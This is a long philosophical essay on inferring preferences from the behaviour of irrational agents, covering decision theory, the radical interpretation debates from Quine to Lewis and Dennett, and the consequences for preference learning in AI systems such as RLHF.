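# Attributing preferences to agents that are not rational: radical interpretation, human values and AI systems

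## What preferences are and how behaviour departs from rational choice

Attributing a preference to an agent means holding that the agent ranks one option above another. Economists, psychologists and engineers mostly do this by watching what the agent chooses and assuming that it chooses rationally. On this assumption, a man who takes tea when he could have had coffee prefers tea. The method fails when the agent does not choose rationally, because the same behaviour then fits many combinations of what the agent wants, what it believes and what mistakes it makes. Observers need something other than behaviour to choose between them. Philosophers call the most general form of this problem radical interpretation, which means working out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings without assuming any of them at the start. The problem became practical when engineers began to build machines that learn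 what people want from their behaviour.

### Preferences and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It compares two things, unlike a liking for X, and it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y.

Beyond that, there is no agreement on what a preference is. Behaviourists in economics treat it as only a pattern in choices; in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping the mental side. Mentalists reply that a preference is a state of mind, while a choice is an action. Their best argument is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone choosing a degree course, for example, ranks the courses by what she thinks they will lead to, so an observer can infer what she wants from her choices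 only if they also know what she believes. Functionalists take a middle position and identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour.

### Expected utility and its axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a person wondering whether to bring an umbrella on a stroll. The numbers are added here for illustration.

| | No rain | Rain |
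|---|---|---|
| Without umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| With umbrella | 6 | 6 |

The entries are utilities. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent wants it. The person also has a credence in rain, a degree of belief measured as a probability. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence in that outcome. If her credence in rain is 0.3, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and taking it has 6, so she leaves it at home. If her credence is 0.5, going without it has an expected utility of 5 and taking it still has 6, so she takes it.

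Now suppose a neighbour sees her leave without it. She may think rain is unlikely. Or she may think it quite likely, at 0.7, but hardly mind getting wet. If getting wet is worth 5 to her rather than 0, going without comes to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, which is still more than 6. Even if the neighbour knows that she chooses rationally, he cannot tell from her choice alone which explanation is right.

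John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if her preferences over gambles obey four axioms. Completeness requires that she can compare any two options, ties allowed. Transitivity requires that if she ranks salad at least as high as soup, and soup at least as high as cake, she ranks salad at least as high as cake. Independence requires that her ranking of two gambles stay the same when someone mixes the same chance of the same third prize into both. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth running. If she meets all four conditions, her choices fix her utilities except for the zero point and the unit. This result, called a representation theorem, does not imply that she has such numbers in her head.

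Each of the axioms can be challenged. Completeness holds automatically for a behaviourist, since the agent always ends up choosing something, but a mentalist can reasonably think that a person has no ranking between two very different goods. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, can keep trading in a circle until her money runs out.

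Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais gave the example in 1953. A person draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many of the same people choose the option that pays $2,500. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both choices.

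Most decision theorists offer expected utility theory as an account of how people ought to choose. Many experiments since the mid-1960s have contradicted it as a description of how people actually choose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). But many people who consider Allais's example keep both of their choices, which together violate the theory, and seem perfectly sane. Violating an axiom shows that the theory doesn't describe a person's choices, but it doesn't settle whether the person has made a mistake.

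### Behaviour as a joint product

Researchers in machine learning have their own vocabulary for this, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put into a compact form. A policy, π, is the full rule for what an agent does in each situation. A reward function, R, gives the numbers that represent what the agent wants in each situation. A planner, p, is the process, rational or biased, that turns a reward function into a policy. So:

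p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the agent's skill, short-sightedness and bias, as well as its false beliefs, because the notation has no separate term for beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an agent in more detail, by its beliefs, its utility function, how it discounts the future and how noisy its choices are. In both schemes, desires, beliefs and a way of choosing together produce behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

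A father who loses every game of chess to his daughter may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and do it skilfully. Watching more games won't show which is true if he plays them all in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer perfect knowledge of the agent's policy (what it would do in every situation), which is far more than any real observer has, and still prove that behaviour alone does not determine the agent's preferences. Economists who assume a rational planner remove one unknown, but they do so by assuming the very thing in doubt.

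### Random error and systematic error

A milder assumption is that people choose rationally apart from some noise. The standard version in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice c is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose salad has a utility of 2 and cake a utility of 1. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. She picks salad about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 per cent at β = 3, and the share approaches 100 per cent as β grows without limit. As long as β is above zero, she picks the better option more often, so an observer with a long enough record of her choices can work out her ranking.

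Systematic errors bias choices in one direction, so a longer record of behaviour only makes the wrong conclusion about preferences look better supported. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats her departures from rational choice as noise may predict every cigarette and still assign her a preference for smoking over quitting.

False belief is the simplest source of such errors. In one of their examples, a walker takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. She may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed, in which case the observer learns little about her tastes from her ending up at the café. Or she may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct road because she knows she would go in.

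Framing occurs when the description of an option changes the choice although the option itself stays the same. A shopper might buy mince labelled "90 per cent lean" but refuse the identical mince labelled "10 per cent fat". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing among the departures that noise models leave out, along with loss aversion and the misjudging of high and low probabilities. Some psychologists think that people construct a preference at the moment somebody asks for it. If they are right, framing may be more than an error, because the shopper had no earlier ranking for the label to distort.

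The third example concerns time. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known model of this pattern. In the simple form that Evans and colleagues use to introduce it, the agent multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d). The $100 now is worth 100, and the $110 tomorrow is worth 55. When both rewards are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, the agent reverses its preference and takes the $100.

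Losing half the value overnight is an unrealistically steep rate, but the reversal also happens at much lower rates. With a discount factor of 1/(1 + kd), any k above 0.1 produces both choices. Exponential discounting, the standard model in economics, cannot produce both because it shrinks value by the same proportion for every extra day, so anyone who takes the $100 today must also take it in 30 days.

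Agents whose preferences switch in this way differ in whether they expect the switch. A naive agent plans as if her later self will stick to the plan, while a sophisticated agent expects to give in and plans around it, like the walker who avoids the doughnuts.

### Salad at the shop, cake on the sofa

A woman buys salad in her weekly shopping on Saturday. On Tuesday evening, with the salad still in the fridge, she orders cake. She does the same for the next two weeks. What does she prefer?

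She may like cake more and choose salad only to impress other people in the queue or to preserve her own idea of herself, then eat what she likes on the sofa. She may like salad more but give in, as a hyperbolic discounter would, when the pleasure of cake is half an hour away. Or her taste may change, so that she wants salad on Saturday and cake on Tuesday, and neither choice is a mistake. In the notation above, the first two readings have opposite reward functions and different planners to match, while the third has a rational planner and a reward function that varies with the situation. All three yield the same policy. The discounting curve doesn't favour the second reading, because it fits the reversal without determining which choice is the error.

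Real shoppers also behave like this. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a free delivery scheme for 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers ordered from a list of 20 foods a week ahead. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to swap up to four items for foods that had also been available the week before. About 46 per cent changed something, and the new baskets held fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that these were chance changes by people with stable preferences.

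An earlier study of more than a million online orders provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010) found that the further ahead the same customers ordered, the larger the share of "should" foods such as vegetables they generally bought, and the smaller the share of "want" foods such as ice cream. Orders placed one day ahead and two days ahead did not show this pattern. They also concede that people may plan ahead in the same circumstances in which they eat better.

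*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) reports a canteen experiment in Bavaria in which 73 participants chose lunches a week ahead and again on the day. On the day they moved towards unhealthier main dishes and healthier desserts, and over whole meals the two shifts roughly cancelled out. So whether a person counts as inconsistent can depend on whether the observer looks at single dishes or whole meals. Inconsistency over food was also unrelated to inconsistency over money, which suggests that the $100 question is a poor way to predict who will be inconsistent about food. The sample is small and, unlike the grocery customers, the participants knew they were in a study, so I would not read the experiment as overturning the American result.

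Letting people bind themselves to their earlier choices does not settle the question. When Sadoff and colleagues let customers give up the chance to swap, 53 per cent did, but the rate was only 44 per cent among those who had swapped before, against 60 per cent among those who had not. The decision to bind oneself is also another choice made in advance, so it only confirms what the woman wants on Saturday, which was already clear.

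### What depends on the answer

A friend who hides the cake menu helps the woman on one reading of her preferences and only annoys her on another. Economists usually favour the long-run preference, a habit that Sadoff and colleagues call "simply tradition". They found that the median inconsistent customer lost about 5 per cent of utility by swapping if judged by the values shown in advance orders, but gained about as much if judged by the values shown at the door.

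Software that learns from behaviour faces the friend's problem on a far larger scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically goes on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to leave. Sessions can therefore get longer because the content is worth more of the user's time, or because the impulsive side makes more of the decisions. The platform observes only the length of the session, so it can make users worse off even if it cares solely about their happiness. The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which amounts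 to choosing the second reading of the woman on the sofa.

The same difficulty arises with AI assistants, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare possible answers, and the system learns a reward function from their comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this method assumes that a reward function describes human preferences well and that people choose roughly according to it. If the raters have systematic biases, the learned function can represent those biases as preferences.

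Another question is what preferences an AI system itself has, if any. Many mentalists deny that machines have preferences, however much their behaviour looks like choice. Functionalists attribute preferences to a machine if the best theory of its behaviour has to include them. If a language model picks one option under one wording and the rival option under another, an observer has to decide whether one of the choices is an error, whether the wording changed the system's preferences, or whether it has no preferences at all.

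## Radical interpretation in Quine, Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

An observer who cannot tell whether the woman prefers salad or cake could ask her. But her answer helps only if the observer knows what her words mean, and people usually learn what a stranger's words mean by assuming they know roughly what the stranger believes and wants. W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each tried to explain how an interpreter could work out a person's meanings, beliefs and desires without already knowing any of them. They disagreed about what evidence the interpreter may use and how much good sense he must assume the other person has.

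### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any he knows. He has no dictionary or bilingual guide, but he can observe what happens around the speakers and whether they assent to or dissent from a sentence. From this evidence he must write a manual for translating their language into his own. Quine called this task radical translation.

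A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", then tries the word himself on other occasions and notes when people agree. Even in this simple case, a speaker's beliefs can affect whether he agrees. He may assent without seeing a rabbit because he has spotted a fly that he knows lives only around rabbits. The linguist doesn't know about the fly, so he will think his guess was wrong.

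Even if Quine's linguist knows exactly when everyone would assent to "Gavagai", the word could still refer to a rabbit, to an undetached part of a rabbit or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because all three are present on the same occasions. He could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would have to translate the words for "is the same as". If he takes them to mean "is part of the same animal as", the answers fit rabbit parts just as well. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other. He also held that no further fact makes one manual correct, so the problem is indeterminacy and not only a shortage of evidence.

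The linguist can keep an odd translation of one word by changing his translation of another. An interpreter can do the same with beliefs and preferences. The neighbour who saw a woman leave without her umbrella can hold that she expected rain or that she didn't, as long as he adjusts his view of how much she minds getting wet.

### Davidson on belief and meaning

Davidson's interpreter looks for a theory that gives the condition under which each of the speaker's sentences is true, which is more than a manual that pairs sentences in two languages. The interpreter starts from the sentences that the speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he does so. Holding a sentence true is a state of mind, so it goes beyond the outward assent that Quine allowed as evidence, but an interpreter can often recognise it without knowing what the sentence means.

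Davidson's example was Kurt, a German speaker who holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. The obvious theory is that the sentence means that it is raining and that Kurt notices the rain, but it could also mean that it is snowing, if Kurt always mistakes rain for snow. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter cannot have detailed information about a speaker's beliefs in advance, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together.

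The principle of charity makes this possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence and correspondence. The interpreter must find the speaker largely consistent (coherence) and largely right about the world they share (correspondence). Correspondence rules out the interpretation on which Kurt always mistakes rain for snow. Quine also used a principle of charity, but he let the linguist drop it where a different reading would be strikingly simpler. Davidson thought nobody could interpret a speaker without charity.

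### Davidson's unified theory

From the late 1970s Davidson added desire to the things an interpreter has to work out. He had run experiments on choice at Stanford in the 1950s, and he came to think that decision theory neglects how people understand their options. A shopper who buys or refuses the same mince depending on its label may be choosing inconsistently, or she may not have realised that the two labels mean the same thing.

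Davidson's unified theory starts from a speaker's preferences for one sentence being true rather than another. In *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, Rabinowicz explains why Davidson chose sentences. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey had shown how to derive a person's credences and utilities from his preferences between gambles of the form "A if C happens, B if it does not". But an observer who knows that someone prefers one gamble to another already knows how that person understands the offer, which is part of what a radical interpreter has to find out. The interpreter can, however, record a preference between two sentences before he understands either of them.

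The interpreter first looks for the words that work like "and", "or" and "not", assuming that the speaker is broadly consistent. He can then apply the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, which assigns a desirability to any sentence the speaker might hope is true. If sentences s and t exclude each other, the desirability of "s or t" is an average of the two, weighted by probability:

des(s or t) = P(s | s or t) × des(s) + P(t | s or t) × des(t)

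Suppose s has a desirability of 10, t has 0 and "s or t" has 7. Then the speaker must think that if one of them is true, there is a probability of 0.7 that it is s. The interpreter has found out something about the speaker's beliefs without knowing what s and t mean. (The numbers themselves come from the speaker's ranking of many sentences, by a representation theorem.)

The interpreter then works out what the sentences mean. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the interpreter matches simple sentences to whatever is noticeable in the surroundings when the speaker assents to them, then uses these matches and the probabilities to interpret more abstract sentences. In one of Davidson's examples, the interpreter guesses that one sentence is about a patter on the roof and another is about rain. If the guess is right, the speaker should think the second sentence more probable once he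 accepts the first.

Davidson's method assumes at its first step that the speaker's preferences are coherent, which may not be true of an irrational agent. If the preferences are circular, for example, the interpreter can't find a consistent set of desirabilities that fits them.

### Lewis and the facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more information. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a person, Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in Karl's, and what Karl's sentences mean. Lewis assumes that two people physically alike in every respect could not differ in any of these.

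Six principles connect the physical facts to the rest. Lewis takes them from the common-sense theory of persons that everybody already uses.

| Principle | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place | A belief that nothing in his life gave him reason to hold |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | A reading on which he raises his arm while thinking that it would be better not to |
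| Truthfulness | Karl tries to say only what is true, and expects the same of the people he talks to | Taking "Ionlay!" to mean that a lion is present if he would happily shout it with no lion about |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences | An endless list of unrelated meanings, one for each sentence |
| Manifestation | Karl is normally disposed to say what he believes | A belief that he would never put into words, though he has no reason to hide it |
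| Triangle | Karl's attitudes are the same in his language as in ours | A strong belief that snow is white alongside a weak belief in his own sentence for it |

Charity and Rationalization matter most for preferences. Lewis first states Charity crudely, as the rule that Karl should believe and want what we do. His improved version requires a single method of learning from evidence that would lead to our beliefs given our evidence and to Karl's beliefs given his. It also requires a single set of basic values that would produce our desires given our beliefs and Karl's desires given his. Both matches need only be approximate, because upbringing changes people, and Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

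Rationalization requires that whatever Karl does has at least as high an expected utility, by his own beliefs and desires, as anything else he could have done. Suppose Karl leaves without an umbrella, with the utilities used earlier. Rationalization allows both of the neighbour's explanations: Karl may think rain unlikely, or he may expect it and hardly mind getting wet. It rules out the reading on which his credence in rain is 0.7 and his utility for getting wet is 0, because going without the umbrella would then have an expected utility of only 3, compared with 6 for taking it. If Karl has just heard a reliable forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain, Charity favours the view that he hardly minds getting wet, because a reasonable person with that evidence would expect rain.

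Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from all his behaviour and evidence, and then the meanings of his words. He thought Davidson's method relied too heavily on speech and neglected what people's other behaviour reveals about their beliefs.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl alone. He compares Karl with a defective pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in memory because of what the state normally does. The faulty machine can be in the same state, and so have the same number in memory, even though the state does something else there. Similarly, Karl may count as desiring fame because he is in an inner state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people, even if a different reading would fit his own behaviour better.

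This helps an interpreter when a person's own behaviour fits several readings. If the woman who orders cake is in a state that in most people is a craving that overrides their plans, then it is such a craving in her too. But the interpreter first has to know what the state is in most people. If their behaviour also fits both a craving that overrides a plan and a change of taste, the interpreter faces the same problem for the whole species.

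### How rational Karl has to be

Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that many philosophers are wrong to take Lewis to mean that Karl's real beliefs and desires are the ones that make him as rational as possible. For Lewis, beliefs and desires are whatever inner states play the roles that common-sense psychology describes, and common-sense psychology does not assume that people are ideally rational. Lewis wrote in 1994 that it attributes to us "a modicum of rationality in our acting, believing, and desiring".

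Elliott points out that Lewis warned against interpreting people as more rational than they are. If the best interpretation were always the most rational one, nobody could make that mistake. He also notes that Lewis described two ways of falling short of ideal rationality. A person's attitudes may fail to work as common sense predicts, or they may work as it predicts and still fall short, because common sense predicts some foolishness.

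The case about Lewis's considered view is strong, but much of the evidence comes from his later papers and private letters. In the 1974 paper, Lewis refers to maximum expected utility, and Elliott counts this among the few places where he used such models without warning that they are idealised. Readers who knew only that paper had some excuse for misreading him.

Elliott also objects to treating Charity and Rationalization as independent constraints, one applied only to Karl's evidence and the other only to his behaviour. On Lewis's fuller theory, a probability function P and a utility function U fit Karl only if, for every course of evidence e that he might receive, he would then act to maximise expected utility by P(· | e) and U, where P(· | e) represents his credences after learning e. What he would have done on other evidence therefore counts too. Suppose that Karl had instead heard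 a forecast that put his credence in rain at 0.6. If getting wet is worth 0 to him, going without the umbrella would be worth 4 and he would have taken the umbrella. If getting wet is worth 5, going without would be worth 7 and he would have left the umbrella at home. His disposition to respond to a different forecast can therefore distinguish the two readings, even though his behaviour on the actual day cannot.

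### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's interpreter wants to predict what something will do, and *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to do this. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer, or evolution, built it to. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player who expects a computer to defend its queen is taking the intentional stance, and can do so without knowing anything about the program.

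Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires in the full sense. This excludes a lectern, because saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the right place predicts nothing that an observer didn't already know.

Critics replied that this makes beliefs and desires useful fictions. Dennett answered in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. For example, a picture might have 900 black and white dots arranged in regular stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Giving the positions of the nine wrong dots takes roughly 90 bits, at about ten bits each, plus the bits needed to state the rule for the stripes. The stripes are real by Dennett's test, although the picture doesn't follow the rule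 exactly. If half the dots were wrong at random, the rule would save nothing, and there would be no stripes.

On this view, irrational behaviour is like the wrong dots. A person can have preferences and sometimes act against them, as long as attributing those preferences to her still helps predict what she does. Dennett accepted the awkward consequence that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and both may predict well. One could describe the woman as a salad lover who gives in, and the other as a cake lover who keeps up appearances. Dennett thought there might then be no deeper fact about which observer was right.

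As Elliott stresses, Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour, not just patterns in it, and he rejected theories that replaced those states with dispositions to behave.

### Charity and humanity

Richard Grandy proposed an alternative to the principle of charity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Under his principle of humanity, the interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires he would expect to have in the other person's circumstances, including mistaken beliefs. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants Paul's statement to be true will take it to be about the man in the garden. The principle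 of humanity leads to the more sensible interpretation, that Paul means the man he can see and has made a mistake anyone in his position would make.

The line between the two principles isn't sharp. Under Lewis's improved version of Charity, we already attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence. Rabinowicz finds a similar idea in Quine, whose linguist imagines himself in the speaker's situation. Rabinowicz finds Davidson less willing to allow for such differences, though more willing to do so for a person's needs and values than for her beliefs.

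The example of the woman with the salad shows how much the choice of principle can matter. By the third Saturday she has twice bought salad and then ordered cake. If she likes salad more and gives in on Tuesdays, she has acted against her own preference and hasn't learned to plan for it. If her taste changes between Saturday and Tuesday, neither choice has to be a mistake, but it is strange that she keeps buying salad for a day when she won't want it. If she buys it only to impress the queue, everything she does makes sense, including leaving it in the fridge. Under a strict principle of charity, where every error counts against a reading, the best reading is therefore that she is showing off, even though this gives her a less admirable motive.

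Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter counts these errors differently. Many people buy vegetables intending to eat them, let them rot, and do the same the following week. An interpreter who has done this himself has no reason to prefer the story about the queue. But he has also given in to temptation, had changes of appetite and tried to impress strangers, so the principle leaves all three readings open. It would also be a poor guide to a creature whose mistakes were unlike ours.

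### Finding attitudes and having them

An interpreter can use the principles as a method for finding out what someone believes and wants, in which case they are rules of thumb about evidence and may sometimes give the wrong answer. A philosopher can instead treat them as an account of what it is to have beliefs and desires, which is explicitly how Lewis meant them. He was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could discover Karl's attitudes.

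Interpretationism is the view that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation assigns to it. Elliott attributes the view to Davidson but hesitates to apply the label to Lewis, because on Lewis's theory an agent can have a desire that the best interpretation of that agent alone would leave out.

The two uses differ most when two interpretations are equally good. If interpretation is only a method, the woman prefers one food and the interpreter doesn't know which. But if the best interpretation settles what she prefers, a tie means that to this extent she has no definite preference. Lewis suggested two ways to describe someone in that position. We may attribute to her only what the tied interpretations agree on, which might be that cake attracts her on a Tuesday evening. Or we may attribute everything that any of them assigns, so that she both does and does not prefer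 salad.

Lewis expected ties between interpretations of people who are not fully rational. If no interpretation satisfies all the principles, several may be equally good compromises, and one of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could differ about someone's beliefs or desires and both satisfy every principle perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show that we had not yet found all the principles. That makes his position hard to refute, but it also means that he assumed, and did not prove, that common sense contains enough principles to rule out two such interpretations.

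### Whether charity leaves room for irrationality

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), Stephen Stich objected that an interpreter who must find people largely rational seems bound to explain away every real case of irrationality. His example was a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass and gives a customer 11 cents change from 25. The boy has plainly made a mistake, but a theory that gives him only the beliefs he ought to have can't describe it. Dennett replied that there may be no exact belief to attribute to the boy, because he only half understands subtraction. To explain what he did, an observer would have to drop the intentional stance and look at how he learned to do sums.

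Davidson replied that we can recognise a person's error only if that person is mostly right. To say that the boy got the change wrong, we have to assume that he knows what money is, wants to be paid and meant to give change. Without these assumptions, we would have no reason to call what he did a mistake in arithmetic, or to think that he was selling anything.

He also tried to explain how someone can act against her own judgement. Marcia Cavell summarises the account in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Normally a belief or desire that causes an action is also a reason for it, but in irrational cases it may not be. Suppose that on Tuesday the woman judges that salad would be better, all things considered. Her desire for cake is a reason to eat cake but not a reason to ignore her overall judgement, yet it causes her to ignore it. Davidson thought this was possible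 because the mind contains partly separate groups of beliefs and desires. People can therefore hold two contradictory beliefs if they keep them apart, although nobody can knowingly accept an outright contradiction.

Colin McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejected the premise that interpretation needs charity. He argued that if people had to be mostly right in order to have beliefs, nobody could raise the sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world. Since philosophers do raise it, he concluded that Davidson was mistaken. Davidson accepted the consequence and held that such general doubts make no sense, so McGinn's argument will persuade only those who think they make sense. The argument also concerns the truth of beliefs more than the rationality of choices.

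Davidson's reply answers the charge that charity rules out irrationality, but it helps much less in deciding which choices are irrational. The woman knows where the shop is, how to order food and what cake tastes like, whether she is weak-willed, changeable or showing off. His account of acting against one's judgement applies only if she still thinks on Tuesday that salad would be better. She might sigh, "I really shouldn't," as she opens the box, and Davidson would count that as evidence that she does. But someone who bought salad to impress the people in a queue might say the same thing to impress whoever was sitting next to her.

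## Why choices underdetermine beliefs and desires even in a rational agent

The woman who buys salad and then orders cake is hard to interpret partly because her choices conflict. But even choices that satisfy every axiom of decision theory do not determine an agent's beliefs and desires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets an observer recover an agent's utilities from her choices, but only for gambles whose probabilities the observer already knows. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey tried to recover her credences as well. Their theorems depend on assumptions that the agent's choices cannot confirm, and without those assumptions very different beliefs and desires fit the same choices equally well.

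### Ramsey's procedure

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey imagined offering someone gambles of the form "A if p is true, B if p is false". Her choice between two such gambles depends on both her credence in p and how much more she likes A than B. To separate these two factors, Ramsey looked for a proposition that she believes to degree one half, and he found a way to identify one without knowing how strongly she wants anything.

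The proposition has to be ethically neutral, which means that she doesn't care in itself whether it is true. Suppose it is that a certain coin will land heads, and that she prefers a weekend away to an evening at home. The observer offers her the weekend on heads and the evening at home on tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If she thought heads more likely, she would want the weekend on heads. If she is indifferent, and c is her credence in heads, then

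c × u(weekend) + (1 − c) × u(home) = c × u(home) + (1 − c) × u(weekend)

Since she doesn't value the two prizes equally, this holds only if c is 0.5.

The observer now uses the coin to build a utility scale. He sets the evening at home at 0 and the weekend at 100. If she is indifferent between dinner out for certain and a toss of the coin for the weekend or the evening at home, dinner is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between the cinema for certain and a toss for dinner or the evening at home, the cinema is worth 25. MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, give the general rule. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", the factor of 0.5 cancels out and leaves

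u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

The observer can therefore tell when two differences in utility are equal, which is all he needs to mark out a scale.

Once he has this scale, he can measure her credence in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between the cinema for certain and a gamble that gives her the weekend if a particular horse wins and the evening at home if it loses. Then 25 = credence × 100, so her credence that the horse will win is 0.25.

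This works only if a prize is worth the same to her however she wins it. If she owns the horse, a weekend away won by betting on it comes with the pleasure of owning a winner. Ramsey allowed for this by treating each prize as a complete account of how things turn out, including whether the horse wins. But to place "a weekend away and my horse wins" on the scale, the observer has to offer it as a prize on a coin toss, and he can't make the horse's victory depend on a coin.

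### What Savage and Jeffrey changed

Savage's version, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), doesn't need a special proposition. He divides the world into states, which the agent doesn't control, and consequences, which she cares about. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage derives credences before utilities. If the agent would rather win a prize if it rains than the same prize if it stays dry, Savage takes her to think rain more probable. He turns this ordering into numbers by comparing rain with finer and finer divisions of the possibilities.

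Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, she can be represented as maximising expected utility with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. This uniqueness holds only among representations in which a consequence has the same utility in every state.

Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), dropped the division between states and consequences. His agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true, so the observer doesn't have to invent strange gambles. But Jeffrey's uniqueness result is weaker. Suppose that tomorrow will bring a storm, sunshine or cloud. Here are two sets of attitudes, with numbers made up for the purpose:

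| Weather | Credence (expects a storm) | Desirability (expects a storm) | Credence (expects sunshine) | Desirability (expects sunshine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Sunshine | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cloud | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both sets of attitudes produce the same ranking of every proposition about the weather, including combinations such as "storm or cloud". Yet in one set she thinks a storm is twice as likely as sunshine, and in the other only half as likely. Her preferences determine only the product of credence and desirability, which is −0.4 for a storm and 0.4 for sunshine in both sets.

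The general rule, with the desirability of a certain truth set at 0, is

new credence = old credence × (1 + k × old desirability)

new desirability = old desirability ÷ (1 + k × old desirability)

The table uses k = 0.5, but any k works if it keeps 1 + k × desirability above zero for every proposition. If her desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, only k = 0 would work and her credences would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, doubt that people's desires are unlimited, and think it odd that anyone should need unlimited desires to have beliefs at all.

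### Ten pounds in the rain

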